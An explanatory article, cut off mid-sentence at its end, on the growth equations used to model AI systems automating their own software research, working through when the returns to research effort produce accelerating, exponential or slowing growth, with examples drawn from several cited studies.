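# Accelerating, steady and slowing growth in models of AI improving its own software

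## The software feedback loop as an equation

A software feedback loop arises when AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the improved software lets the same computers do more research. "Software" here means nearly everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. Economists and AI researchers describe the loop with a differential equation from economic growth theory. One number in that equation, the returns to research effort (r), determines whether software growth accelerates towards infinity in finite time, continues at a steady percentage rate, or slows down.

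The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find.

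AI companies have automated a good deal of their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The equation describes a later stage, when AI does all the research and development.

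### An example with papers

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the loop with an example simple enough to work out by hand. A fixed set of chips runs some number of identical AIs, each able to do every task in software research. Progress is measured in papers, and each AI writes one a month. Research reduces the computing power each AI needs, so the same chips can run more of them, but it never makes an individual AI more productive.

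At the start, the chips hold one AI, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the chips hold two AIs. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it requires.

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes six papers, which two AIs write in 3 months. The one after that takes eighteen papers, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before it. Eth and Davidson call this outcome a fizzle.

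Now suppose the requirement rises by only half with each doubling. Two AIs write the three papers for the next doubling in 1.5 months, and four AIs write the 4.5 papers for the following one in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The durations 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on form a geometric series with a sum of 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings and reaches infinity at month 8.

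If the requirement exactly doubles each time, from two papers to four to eight, the workforce grows just as fast, so every doubling takes 2 months and growth is exponential.

Research gets harder in every version of the example, including the one that runs to infinity, so the fact that good ideas run out is not by itself an argument against acceleration. The workforce doubles with each doubling of the software, so growth accelerates if the work needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more.

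### Software level, growth rate and research effort

The software level (S) is the amount of AI research labour that a fixed stock of computing power can supply. In the example it is the number of AIs on the chips. Chan and colleagues show roughly how to calculate the labour supply for a real company. They estimate that OpenAI can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or piece of a word), and that an AI doing one researcher's work for a day produces half a million. That gives about 20 million researchers, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, assuming an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. If better software halved the tokens needed for a day's work, the same chips would supply 40 million researchers, doubling S.

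Better software also makes AI more capable, which a count of copies misses. Eth and Davidson therefore count a new model that costs the same to run as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as twice as many copies of the old model would. This keeps the algebra simple but makes S harder to measure. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability, and they call the assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability "potentially questionable". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly notes that a model whose variable is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work soars, but doesn't show how intelligent the individual systems become.

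The growth rate (g) is the proportional rate at which S rises, (dS/dt)/S. At a constant growth rate, the doubling time is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If S doubles every two months, g is about 0.35 per month.

Research effort (E) is the quantity of labour at work on software at a given moment. Today most models count human researchers here. The feedback loop closes under two assumptions: AI supplies all the labour, and the stock of chips devoted to running it, C, stays fixed. Research effort is then simply

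E = C × S

and doubling S doubles the effort that goes into raising S further.

Modellers hold the stock of chips fixed to find out whether software could sustain acceleration by itself, although nobody expects AI companies to stop buying chips. The question has practical importance because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use improved software almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the assumption of a fixed stock as conservative, since more chips would add to research effort. But researchers also use chips to run experiments, and the equation treats thinking as the only input to progress. Epoch AI concedes that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power experiments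 need.

### The equation

The starting point is a law for the production of ideas that economists apply to many technologies:

g = θ × S^(−β) × E^p

Here θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. Putting C × S in place of E and collecting the constants into a single k gives the equation for the feedback loop:

(dS/dt)/S = k × S^(p − β)

The labour exponent (p) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labour at a given moment. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 2^p, so the pace doubles if p = 1 but rises by only 41% if p = 0.5. Values below 1 reflect duplicated work, problems that researchers have to solve in sequence, and experiments that everyone has to wait for. Economists call the wasted part of parallel work the "stepping on toes" effect.

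The difficulty exponent (β) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If effort stays the same while S doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. Ord calls this effect "fishing out", meaning that the easy improvements are found first. In the paper-writing example, β is 1 if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before, about 1.58 if it takes three times as many, and about 0.58 if it takes 1.5 times as many.

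Their ratio is the returns to research effort, r = p/β. Their difference is the acceleration exponent, s = p − β, and since β = p/r one can also write it as

s = p(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^s. If r is above 1, s is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, s is negative and growth slows. If r is 1, s is zero and g stays at k. In the accelerating version of the paper-writing example, s is about 0.42, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 4/3 and takes three quarters as long as the last.

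The sign of s depends only on r, and p determines the size of s for a given r. Eth and Davidson leave the stepping-on-toes effect out of their graphs, which amounts to setting p = 1. They call this unrealistic and note that including the effect would bring every trajectory closer to the exponential one. They expect the effect to be weaker among AIs than among people, because copies of one system can coordinate more easily.

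The constant k affects how fast software improves, but not whether growth accelerates, stays steady or slows. It contains the stock of chips, so a company with twice as many chips has a k 2^p times as large and moves through the same sequence of software levels 2^p times as fast. A one-time purchase of chips therefore cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion in this model. This result does not cover continuous growth in chips, which requires an equation that includes time explicitly.

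### Returns as doublings per doubling

Eth and Davidson define r without mentioning exponents. For them it is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where the cumulative total includes all the work anyone has ever done in the field. Call that total R. With a constant a, their definition and the feedback loop together take two lines:

S = a × R^r, and dR/dt = C × S

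(dS/dt)/S = r × (dR/dt)/R = r × C × S/R = r × C × a^(1/r) × S^(1 − 1/r)

This is the same equation with p = 1 and β = 1/r. For other values of p, the two definitions still agree when effort grows at a steady rate. Each time effort doubles, cumulative effort also doubles, and software growth settles at p/β doublings over the same period. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the record of human research, before any AI can improve its own software without human researchers.

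The paper-writing example fits this definition exactly if some papers already exist when it begins. In the accelerating version, if there are four papers at the start, the total goes from 4 to 6 to 9 to 13.5. It rises by half with each doubling of software, so r = 1.71. In the version where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r = 0.63. The only difference is that the equation lets S rise smoothly, whereas the example adds new AIs only when a doubling is complete. In the accelerating version of the equation, each doubling still takes three quarters as long as the one before, but every doubling is shorter than in the example, so S becomes infinite after about 5.6 months rather than 8.

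The power law that links S to R is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson argue that researchers find easy ideas first and that each idea improves software by some percentage, so steady percentage gains need ever more work. They also point to manufacturing, where costs in industries from aircraft to solar panels have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But those savings come largely from practice on the production line and much less from research. Eth and Davidson list the power law among the assumptions that, if wrong, could overturn their analysis.

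### Two meanings of r

Readers who move between papers on this subject will meet a second r. Ord writes the feedback loop as

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the efficiency of AI systems and plays the part of S. His r is the whole exponent. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(r − 1), so Ord's r equals 1 + s. Cunningham and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "total elasticity", meaning the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one per cent. They add it up from separate paths through the loop. In terms of p and β, the direct effect of existing software on further discovery contributes 1 − β, and the effect that runs through AI labour contributes p.

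Both conventions put the threshold at one, so the mix-up is easy to miss, but the same value of r means different growth away from the threshold. When Eth and Davidson set r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling of one month is followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days. In Ord's notation, r = 3 means that s = 2, and each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last. No value of p/β can produce that speed-up if p is at most 1 and ideas get harder to find, because s is then always less than 1 and Ord's exponent is always less than 2.

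| r = p/β | s, if p = 1 | Ord's exponent, if p = 1 | Ord's exponent, if p = 0.5 | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.63 (papers triple) | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 1 (papers double) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.71 (papers rise by half) | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.63 |

When p = 1, r equals 1/(2 − Ord's exponent). From here on, r means p/β, and Ord's exponent appears as 1 + s.

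The two conventions are more closely related than the table suggests. With p = 1, cumulative effort obeys dR/dt = C × a × R^r, which is Ord's equation with R in place of A. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example of this in which 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back into the inputs, which grow by 1%. At 400 units of input, the output is 80 and the growth rate is 2%; at 800 units, they are 320 and 4%. Output doubles twice for each doubling of input, so r = 2, and the growth rate doubles whenever the inputs do. The growth rate rises by only 41% with each doubling of output, as s = 0.5 implies.

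### Where the equation comes from and why the regime matters

The law for the production of ideas goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models of growth through research had a "scale effect", by which a larger research workforce produces faster growth, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted it. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. With β above zero the law can accommodate both facts, since a fixed number of researchers yields ever slower growth and a steadily growing number can hold growth steady. (Jones's objection to models that need an exponent to take one exact value bears on the case r = 1, and gets a section of its own.)

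In Jones's account, the extra researchers come from population growth. The models of AI replace this with E = C × S, so that research produces its own researchers. Ord traces this substitution to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, who applied it to computer hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an economy with several research sectors. In that model, growth becomes explosive when two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns: feedback between fields of research, and feedback from higher output, which makes more money available for research.

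People care which regime holds because accelerating growth could leave less time to respond. Chan and colleagues describe years of AI progress arriving within months, and they list three dangers: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, humans could lose oversight of the systems doing the research, and one company or state could gain enough of a lead to escape the usual checks on its power. Eth and Davidson add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, but a software explosion could take place on chips that a company already owns.

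## Solving the equation when computing power is fixed

The feedback equation, g = k × S^s, gives the growth rate at any software level, but not when software reaches that level. Finding the timing requires solving for S as a function of time, and the easiest way to start is to work out how the growth rate changes.

### A law for the growth rate

Because g is proportional to S^s, a 1% rise in S changes g by about s per cent. S rises at the proportional rate g, so g changes at the proportional rate s × g:

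(dg/dt)/g = s × g, which is the same as dg/dt = s × g²

The software level and the constant k no longer appear. Anyone who knows the current growth rate and s can therefore calculate every later growth rate without knowing how many chips the company has or how good its software is.

The law is easier to use upside down. By the chain rule, the reciprocal 1/g changes at the rate −(dg/dt)/g², which is simply −s. If g0 is the growth rate at the start, then

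1/g(t) = 1/g0 − s × t

This is a straight line. Multiplying 1/g by 0.693 gives the current doubling time, which is the time S would take to double if growth held at its present rate. The current doubling time therefore shrinks by the same amount every month when s is positive, stays the same when s is zero, and lengthens by the same amount every month when s is negative.

Suppose growth starts at 0.2 per month and s is 0.5. Then 1/g starts at 5 months and falls by half a month every month. After 4 months 1/g is 3, so g is 0.33 per month. After 8 months 1/g is 1, so g is 1 per month. After 10 months 1/g reaches zero and the growth rate is infinite. Although 1/g falls at a constant pace, g rises sharply near the end because it is one divided by a number close to zero. If s is −0.5 instead, 1/g rises by half a month every month, and after 10 months the growth rate has halved to 0.1 per month.

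Since g/g0 equals (S/S0)^s, where S0 is the starting level, S/S0 equals (g/g0)^(1/s) whenever s is not zero. Substituting the straight line into that expression gives the solutions for S.

### Above the threshold

If r is above 1, s is positive and

S(t) = S0 × (1 − s × g0 × t)^(−1/s)

The bracket starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. It reaches zero, and S becomes infinite, at the blow-up time

t* = 1/(s × g0)

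In the example just given, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 months. Doubling either the starting growth rate or s halves t*. When r is only slightly above 1, s is close to zero, so the blow-up is far in the future.

The shape of the curve is clearer in terms of the time left:

S(t) = S0 × (t*/(t* − t))^(1/s), and g(t) = 1/(s × (t* − t))

Growth that follows a power of 1/(t* − t) is called hyperbolic. Whenever the time left halves, the growth rate doubles and S rises by a factor of 2^(1/s). With s = 0.5 that factor is four, so S reaches 4 times its starting level at 5 months, halfway to the blow-up, then 16 times after 7.5 months and 100 times after 9. All growth beyond a hundredfold happens in the last month. The time left is always 1/(s × g), where g is the current growth rate, so a forecaster can calculate it at any moment without knowing how fast S grew earlier. Because the time left is inversely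 proportional to s, the blow-up is twice as far away as forecast if the true s is half the estimate.

People were fitting such curves long before anyone applied them to software. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The curve was proportional to 1/(t* − t), which corresponds to s = 1, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, noted that the population was still finite. Chan and colleagues take the infinity in the software equation as a sign that the model has stopped applying, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The equation no longer reaches infinity if it includes a limit on how good software can become.

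### At the threshold

If r is exactly 1, s is zero, the line for 1/g is flat, and

S(t) = S0 × e^(g0 × t)

Software improves by the same percentage every month forever, because the AI workforce grows just fast enough to make up for research getting harder.

The exponential solution belongs to the same family as the hyperbolic one, because (1 − s × g0 × t)^(−1/s) tends to e^(g0 × t) as s tends to zero from either side. The solution therefore doesn't jump at the threshold. Over any fixed period, a path with r close enough to 1 stays close to the exponential, though the two eventually separate.

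### Below the threshold

If r is below 1, s is negative. Writing |s| for its size without the minus sign,

S(t) = S0 × (1 + |s| × g0 × t)^(1/|s|)

The bracket now grows linearly with time, and S is a power of it. If p = 1, the exponent is r/(1 − r). S then grows roughly as the ninth power of time at r = 0.9, as the power 2.3 at r = 0.7, and linearly at r = 0.5. At r = 1/3, it grows as the square root of time, so each gain of the same size takes longer than the one before.

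In all these cases, S grows without limit while its growth rate falls towards zero. After a long time, g is close to 1/(|s| × t), which does not depend on g0. Two companies with the same s but very different initial growth rates therefore end up growing at nearly the same percentage rate, although the one that started faster keeps a higher level of software.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, criticize the economics literature for treating any growth slower than exponential as stagnation. They quote one description of such an economy, in which development "grinds to a halt". They start from the law for the growth rate derived above, with a "damping coefficient" in place of −s. A coefficient of zero gives exponential growth, and a coefficient of one gives linear growth. Any coefficient between zero and infinity gives growth without bound, and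 only an infinite coefficient gives real stagnation.

Groth and colleagues also fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, where growth began at 2.3% a year in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, where it began at 12.4%. With those values, German growth halves in under six years and British growth in about 256. The fit was very good, but they do not take it as proof of damped growth, because an economy settling into steady exponential growth could produce similar figures. The results do show that the formula can describe real slowdowns of very different speeds.

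When r is below 1, the straight line for 1/g, extended backwards, reaches zero at a time 1/(|s| × g0) before the start, where the formula gives S = 0. A slowing path therefore has a beginning date, just as an explosive path has an end date. Groth and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since a growth law may hold only for a particular period of history. For AI, the law in any case applies only once AI systems have taken over all the research.

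### Why growth does not settle at a steady rate

A common statement about models in which ideas get harder to find is that growth settles at a fixed exponential rate. That is correct for the model Jones proposed, because the number of researchers there grows with the population. Suppose research effort grows from outside at a rate n. In the law for the production of ideas, g = θ × S^(−β) × E^p, the growing effort pushes g up at the rate p × n, and the increasing difficulty pulls it down at the rate β × g. The two cancel when

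g = (p/β) × n = r × n

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and r is 0.7, software growth settles at 2.8% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, software growth slows toward zero.

When the stock of chips is fixed, only increases in S can raise research effort. Below the threshold, S does not raise it fast enough, so the growth rate keeps falling. If the stock of chips kept growing, growth could settle at a positive rate.

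The endless rise in S also depends on someone continuing to pay for the research. Groth and colleagues work out what a planner would do in an economy with a constant population and ideas that get harder to find. A planner who gives less weight to later generations eventually moves all workers from research to production, and growth stops. A planner who weights all generations equally can keep a constant share of workers in research, and knowledge then rises as a power of time. The feedback equation assumes that a fixed number of chips stays on research, even if they could earn more elsewhere. A company facing ever slower progress might well move them to other uses.

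### When people still do part of the research

The solutions assume that AI does all the research, but a model without that assumption leads to the same three outcomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a growing share of them, but never quite all. Chips and human staff stay fixed. Better software lets AI get more done per chip on the tasks it can already do, and also lets it do more of the tasks.

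Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own returns to research effort, and the smaller return determines the long-run outcome. Efficiency gains alone add AI labour to some tasks, but human labour still limits progress on the rest. Capability gains alone spread the same AI labour over more tasks. As software improves, s tends towards β times the smaller return minus β, which is the same as p − β in the simple model. Growth then slows, holds steady or blows up depending on whether the smaller return is below, at or above 1. The formulas for S hold only approximately at first, because s is still changing.

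Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likely constraint. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. If p = 1, growth is slower than linear at the bottom of that range and reaches infinity in a finite time at the top. In his simulations, which sample each input from its range of uncertainty, 49% of draws are explosive. These estimates are too uncertain to show which of the solutions applies.

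### Counting in doublings

It is often more convenient to work with whole doublings than with growth rates. Setting S equal to 2 × S0 in the solution gives the length of the first doubling:

T1 = (1 − 2^(−s))/(s × g0)

This holds for positive and negative s alike. Since each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the last. If s is positive, the ratio is below 1 and the durations form a geometric series with a finite sum:

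t* = T1 + T1 × 2^(−s) + T1 × 2^(−2s) + … = T1/(1 − 2^(−s))

For the accelerating version of the paper-writing example, the formula gives 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, as before. The smooth version has the same ratio, but its first doubling takes only 1.41 months, so the formula gives 1.41/(1 − 0.75) ≈ 5.6 months, which also matches the earlier result.

Solomonoff's model of AI-designed hardware, which Ord recounts, provides another easy check of the formula. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the digital researchers who design the next chips, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 2 years, the formula gives a total of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years, which matches Solomonoff's date.

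"Doubling time" can mean two different things here. At a constant growth rate, T1 is 0.693/g0, but when growth is accelerating, S finishes its first doubling sooner because g rises along the way. Li and colleagues give an example with s = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is 0.693/g0, the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. If 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling, the blow-up comes after 19.00 months. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires knowing which meaning each one uses.

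The value 0.39 comes from Chan and colleagues, who take 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling. They calculate how long the growth rate would take to rise tenfold, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Adding up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, they get about 17 months. The same answer follows from the fact that 1/g falls in a straight line. When g has risen tenfold, 1/g has lost 90% of its starting value, which always takes 90% of the time to blow-up, here 17.1 of 19.0 months. Software by then is about 370 times better than at the start.

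Both inputs to that date, s and the starting pace, are open to question. Chan and colleagues get s = 0.39 by averaging estimates from three subfields of AI research, and the average for p is 1.40. A labour exponent of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. With the same r of about 1.39 but p = 1, s falls to 0.28, the blow-up moves from 19 months to almost 26, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. A faster starting pace would bring the blow-up nearer. Their first doubling time of 4.5 months reflects software progress in recent years, but a workforce of millions of AI researchers might begin much faster. If the first doubling took one month, every time in the calculation would be divided by 4.5.

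### Fizzles and explosions with numbers

Eth and Davidson assume, mainly for illustration, that the first doubling takes one month. Their graphs use p = 1, which makes s equal to 1 − 1/r.

With r = 0.7, s is −0.43 and each doubling takes 2^0.43 = 1.35 times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson derive this figure differently. One doubling of software requires 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of cumulative research, which multiplies the total by 2.69. Each doubling therefore needs 2.69 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AIs do the work, so it takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. After the first doubling, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. All five take about 300 days and make software 32 times better, which matches their estimate of roughly 30-fold growth in a little under a year.

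They thought in 2025 that this might be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including gains from spending on chips. So a year of "fizzle" could look much like the boom before it, but from a far higher starting point. Growth slows afterwards. By the formula, software improves about 46-fold over the whole first year, fourfold in the second and 2.4-fold in the third.

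With r = 3, s is 0.67 and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The blow-up time is 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 months. About 19 hours before the blow-up, software is a thousand times better than at the start.

The software levels below are multiples of the starting level, and each path takes one month over its first doubling.

| Time since the start | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2 | 2 |
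| 2 months | 3.4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 months | 4.3 | 5.7 | 49 |
| 12 months | 46 | 4,096 | infinite since month 2.7 |

Most of the difference between the growth regimes appears late. The slowing and explosive paths differ by a factor of about two after two months, and by a factor of eleven two weeks later.

In Eth and Davidson's third case, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Because r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but only by 8%. They put the first year's total at 30 doublings, which would have taken five years at the pace of about six a year when they were writing. The formula gives 31 doublings in the first year, 8 in the second and 5 in the third. Thirty-one doublings is a two-billion-fold improvement on the same chips, which is possible only if software has that much room to improve.

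This fizzle stays ahead of the explosion with r = 3 until about two hours before the explosive path becomes infinite on day 82. The fizzle makes software a thousand times better in 43 days, while the explosive path takes 81. The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but g0 can matter more for how much software improves in the first weeks or months, the period that a company or government would have to deal with first.

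The next table gives the solutions for a fixed stock of chips. The formula for S is the same on both sides of the threshold, and only the sign of s differs.

| | r below 1 (s negative) | r = 1 (s zero) | r above 1 (s positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software level, S(t) | S0 × (1 − s × g0 × t)^(−1/s), a power of time | S0 × e^(g0 × t), exponential | S0 × (1 − s × g0 × t)^(−1/s), hyperbolic |
| Growth rate, g(t) | g0/(1 − s × g0 × t), falling | g0, constant | g0/(1 − s × g0 × t), rising |
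| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2^(−s), more than 1 | 1 | 2^(−s), less than 1 |
| Long-run behaviour | S rises without bound while g falls towards zero | S rises without bound at a steady percentage rate | S and g become infinite at t* = 1/(s × g0) |

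## Calculating how slowly acceleration starts just above the threshold

How far off the blow-up is when r is barely above 1 follows from the formula t* = 1/(s × g0). Replacing s with p(r − 1)/r gives

t* = (1/(p × g0)) × (1 + 1/(r − 1))

Close to the threshold, s is about p(r − 1) and the blow-up time grows like 1/(r − 1). If r is ten times closer to 1, the blow-up happens almost ten times later.

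Moving r from just below 1 to just above it changes the long-run outcome abruptly but the first year only slightly. Suppose three projects have software that doubles once a month at the start, with p = 1 and r equal to 0.99, 1 and 1.01. Only the third project's software ever reaches infinity, and it takes 12 years. After one year, the three projects' software is about 2,900, 4,100 and 5,900 times better than at the start. By then, growth is 8% slower than at the start in the first project and 9% faster in the third.

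*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same smooth crossing in a model that follows a small improvement through successive rounds of AI development. A "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from round to round if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Their growth rate passes smoothly through zero as the number crosses 1, so a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary acceleration.

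Taking the logarithm of S as the measure of capability translates Burtsev's model into the feedback equation. The reproduction number is then r, and a small percentage lead grows at the rate s × g. With r = 1.1, p = 1 and monthly doublings, that rate is about 6% a month. Burtsev's formula also allows for the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. A delay of three months would cut the rate to about 2% a month.

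### Half the wait passes before the growth rate doubles

Because 1/g falls linearly to zero, the growth rate g reaches m times its starting value after a fraction 1 − 1/m of the time to the blow-up. It has therefore doubled after half of that time and risen tenfold after nine tenths of it.

These fractions do not depend on s, so they hold for every s above zero, whether the blow-up is three months or thirty years away. If a company's growth rate doubled over eight months, the blow-up in the model would come eight months later. The growth rate would double again in the first four of those months, and again in the next two.

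How much software improves in the meantime does depend on s. Since g is proportional to S^s, n doublings of software multiply the growth rate by 2^(s × n), so the growth rate doubles when n = 1/s. That takes two doublings of software if s is 0.5 and twenty if s is 0.05.

Tadepalli expresses the same relationship in terms of research. Ignoring duplicated work, each extra 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by about (r − 1)%. At r = 1.1 the increase is about 0.1%, so the growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of cumulative research. With p = 1, those ten doublings produce eleven doublings of software, which matches 1/s.

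### Three cases with the same starting speed

The cases below are worked examples, not published forecasts. They use p = 1 and set the initial doubling time, defined as 0.693/g0, to one month.

| r | s | Blow-up time | When the growth rate has doubled | Software level then | When the growth rate is up tenfold | Software level then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 months | 2.2 months | 8 times the start | 3.9 months | 1,000 times |
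| 1.1 | 0.091 | 15.9 months | 7.9 months | 2,048 times | 14.3 months | 10^11 times |
| 1.01 | 0.0099 | 12.1 years | 6.1 years | 2.5 × 10^30 times | 10.9 years | 10^101 times |

With r = 1.5, the growth rate doubles after three doublings of software, and the whole process lasts a little over four months. With r = 1.1, the growth rate doubles after eleven doublings of software, which take eight months. Software is then 2,048 times better than at the start, compared with about 250 times if growth had stayed at its initial rate. That is a large gap, but the growth rate has risen by only about 9% per month on average.

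With r = 1.01, the growth rate doubles only after software has doubled 101 times. By then, the same chips would have to do about 10^30 times as much research work as at the start. In the model, the software level becomes infinite after 12 years, but real software would almost certainly reach its limits long before the acceleration became large.

If one month is instead the actual length of the first doubling, the blow-up comes at 4.8 months rather than 4.3 for r = 1.5, and at 16.4 months rather than 15.9 for r = 1.1. The choice of definition matters proportionally less near the threshold because the growth rate there hardly changes during the first doubling.

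Cases like these matter because several published estimates of r are close to 1. Tadepalli compares his estimate of 1.07 with estimates from other areas of computing, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Under the assumptions of the table, growth blows up after about 3 months if r is 1.89, 7 months if it is 1.26 and 22 months if it is 1.07, but never if it is 0.83. With r at 1.07, software would have to become about 40,000 times better before its growth rate doubled.

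When r is just above the threshold, a small error in r greatly changes the predicted time to blow-up. Raising r from 1.05 to 1.15 shortens that time from 30 months to 11, and a change in r of 0.1 is well within the uncertainty of any of these estimates. A blow-up date calculated from an r this close to the threshold therefore mostly reflects the error in r.

Li and colleagues prove that if s could lie anywhere down to zero, the average wait for the blow-up can be infinite even when the blow-up is certain. In a numerical check, they assume that s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With monthly doublings at the start, the simple formula puts the blow-up more than T months away whenever s is less than 1.44/T. The chance of waiting more than 100 months is then 1.4%, and the chance of waiting more than 1,000 months is 0.14%.

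Waits ten times as long are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of waiting times, such as 10 to 100 months, adds about 3.3 months to the average. These ranges continue without end, so the average is infinite. The median is still finite, at 2.9 months, because half the time s is above 0.5 and the blow-up comes within that period. Li and colleagues prove the general result for a version of the model in which ideas arrive at random. The result requires only a positive probability density at s = 0, so a forecaster who can't rule out values of r just above 1 should report a median or a range instead of an average.

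### How the labour exponent stretches the timetable

All three cases assume that doubling the AI workforce doubles the pace of research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gets a lower p by multiplying an exponent for wasted parallel work by one for the need to run experiments. If these were 0.6 and 0.5, p would be 0.3.

For a given r, the labour exponent p changes the size of s but not its sign, so it affects how quickly growth speeds up or slows down but not the threshold between the two. At r = 1.1, each doubling takes 6% less time than the last if p = 1, but only 2% less if p = 0.3.

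The blow-up time is inversely proportional to p. With r = 1.1 and the same initial doubling time of one month, lowering p from 1 to 0.3 moves the blow-up from 16 months to 53, or about four and a half years. The growth rate takes 26 months to double instead of 8. In those 26 months, software doubles almost 37 times and becomes about 10^11 times better than at the start. With p = 1, it is only 2,048 times better when the growth rate has doubled.

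This comparison holds r fixed, so β falls in proportion to p. If p fell from 1 to 0.3 while β stayed the same, r would drop from 1.1 to 0.33 and growth would slow down. So p can affect whether growth accelerates unless r is held fixed.

The comparison leaves out that a low p also reduces the starting speed. Forethought imagines that full automation multiplies research labour by 900. Research would then go 900 times as fast with p = 1, but only about 7.7 times as fast with p = 0.3. Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, which draws partly on surveys of AI researchers, is 8. A low labour exponent therefore delays the blow-up through both g0 and s.

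### Limits to parallel research

Even when p is low, the equation implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If p is 0.3, a thousandfold speed-up takes ten billion times as many researchers, and above the threshold the feedback loop eventually supplies them. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers arbitrarily fast progress implausible. No number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

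Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort equals either the raw supply of researchers and equipment or the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Better technology can raise that limit, but the limit is finite at any given moment.

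The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

Trammell gives no length for the delay in months or years, and notes that the parameter that determines it "has barely been studied". A simplified version, which is not in the report, shows how much could depend on it. Suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to S^q while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to S. Once the ceiling binds, useful effort grows like S^q, and the acceleration exponent becomes

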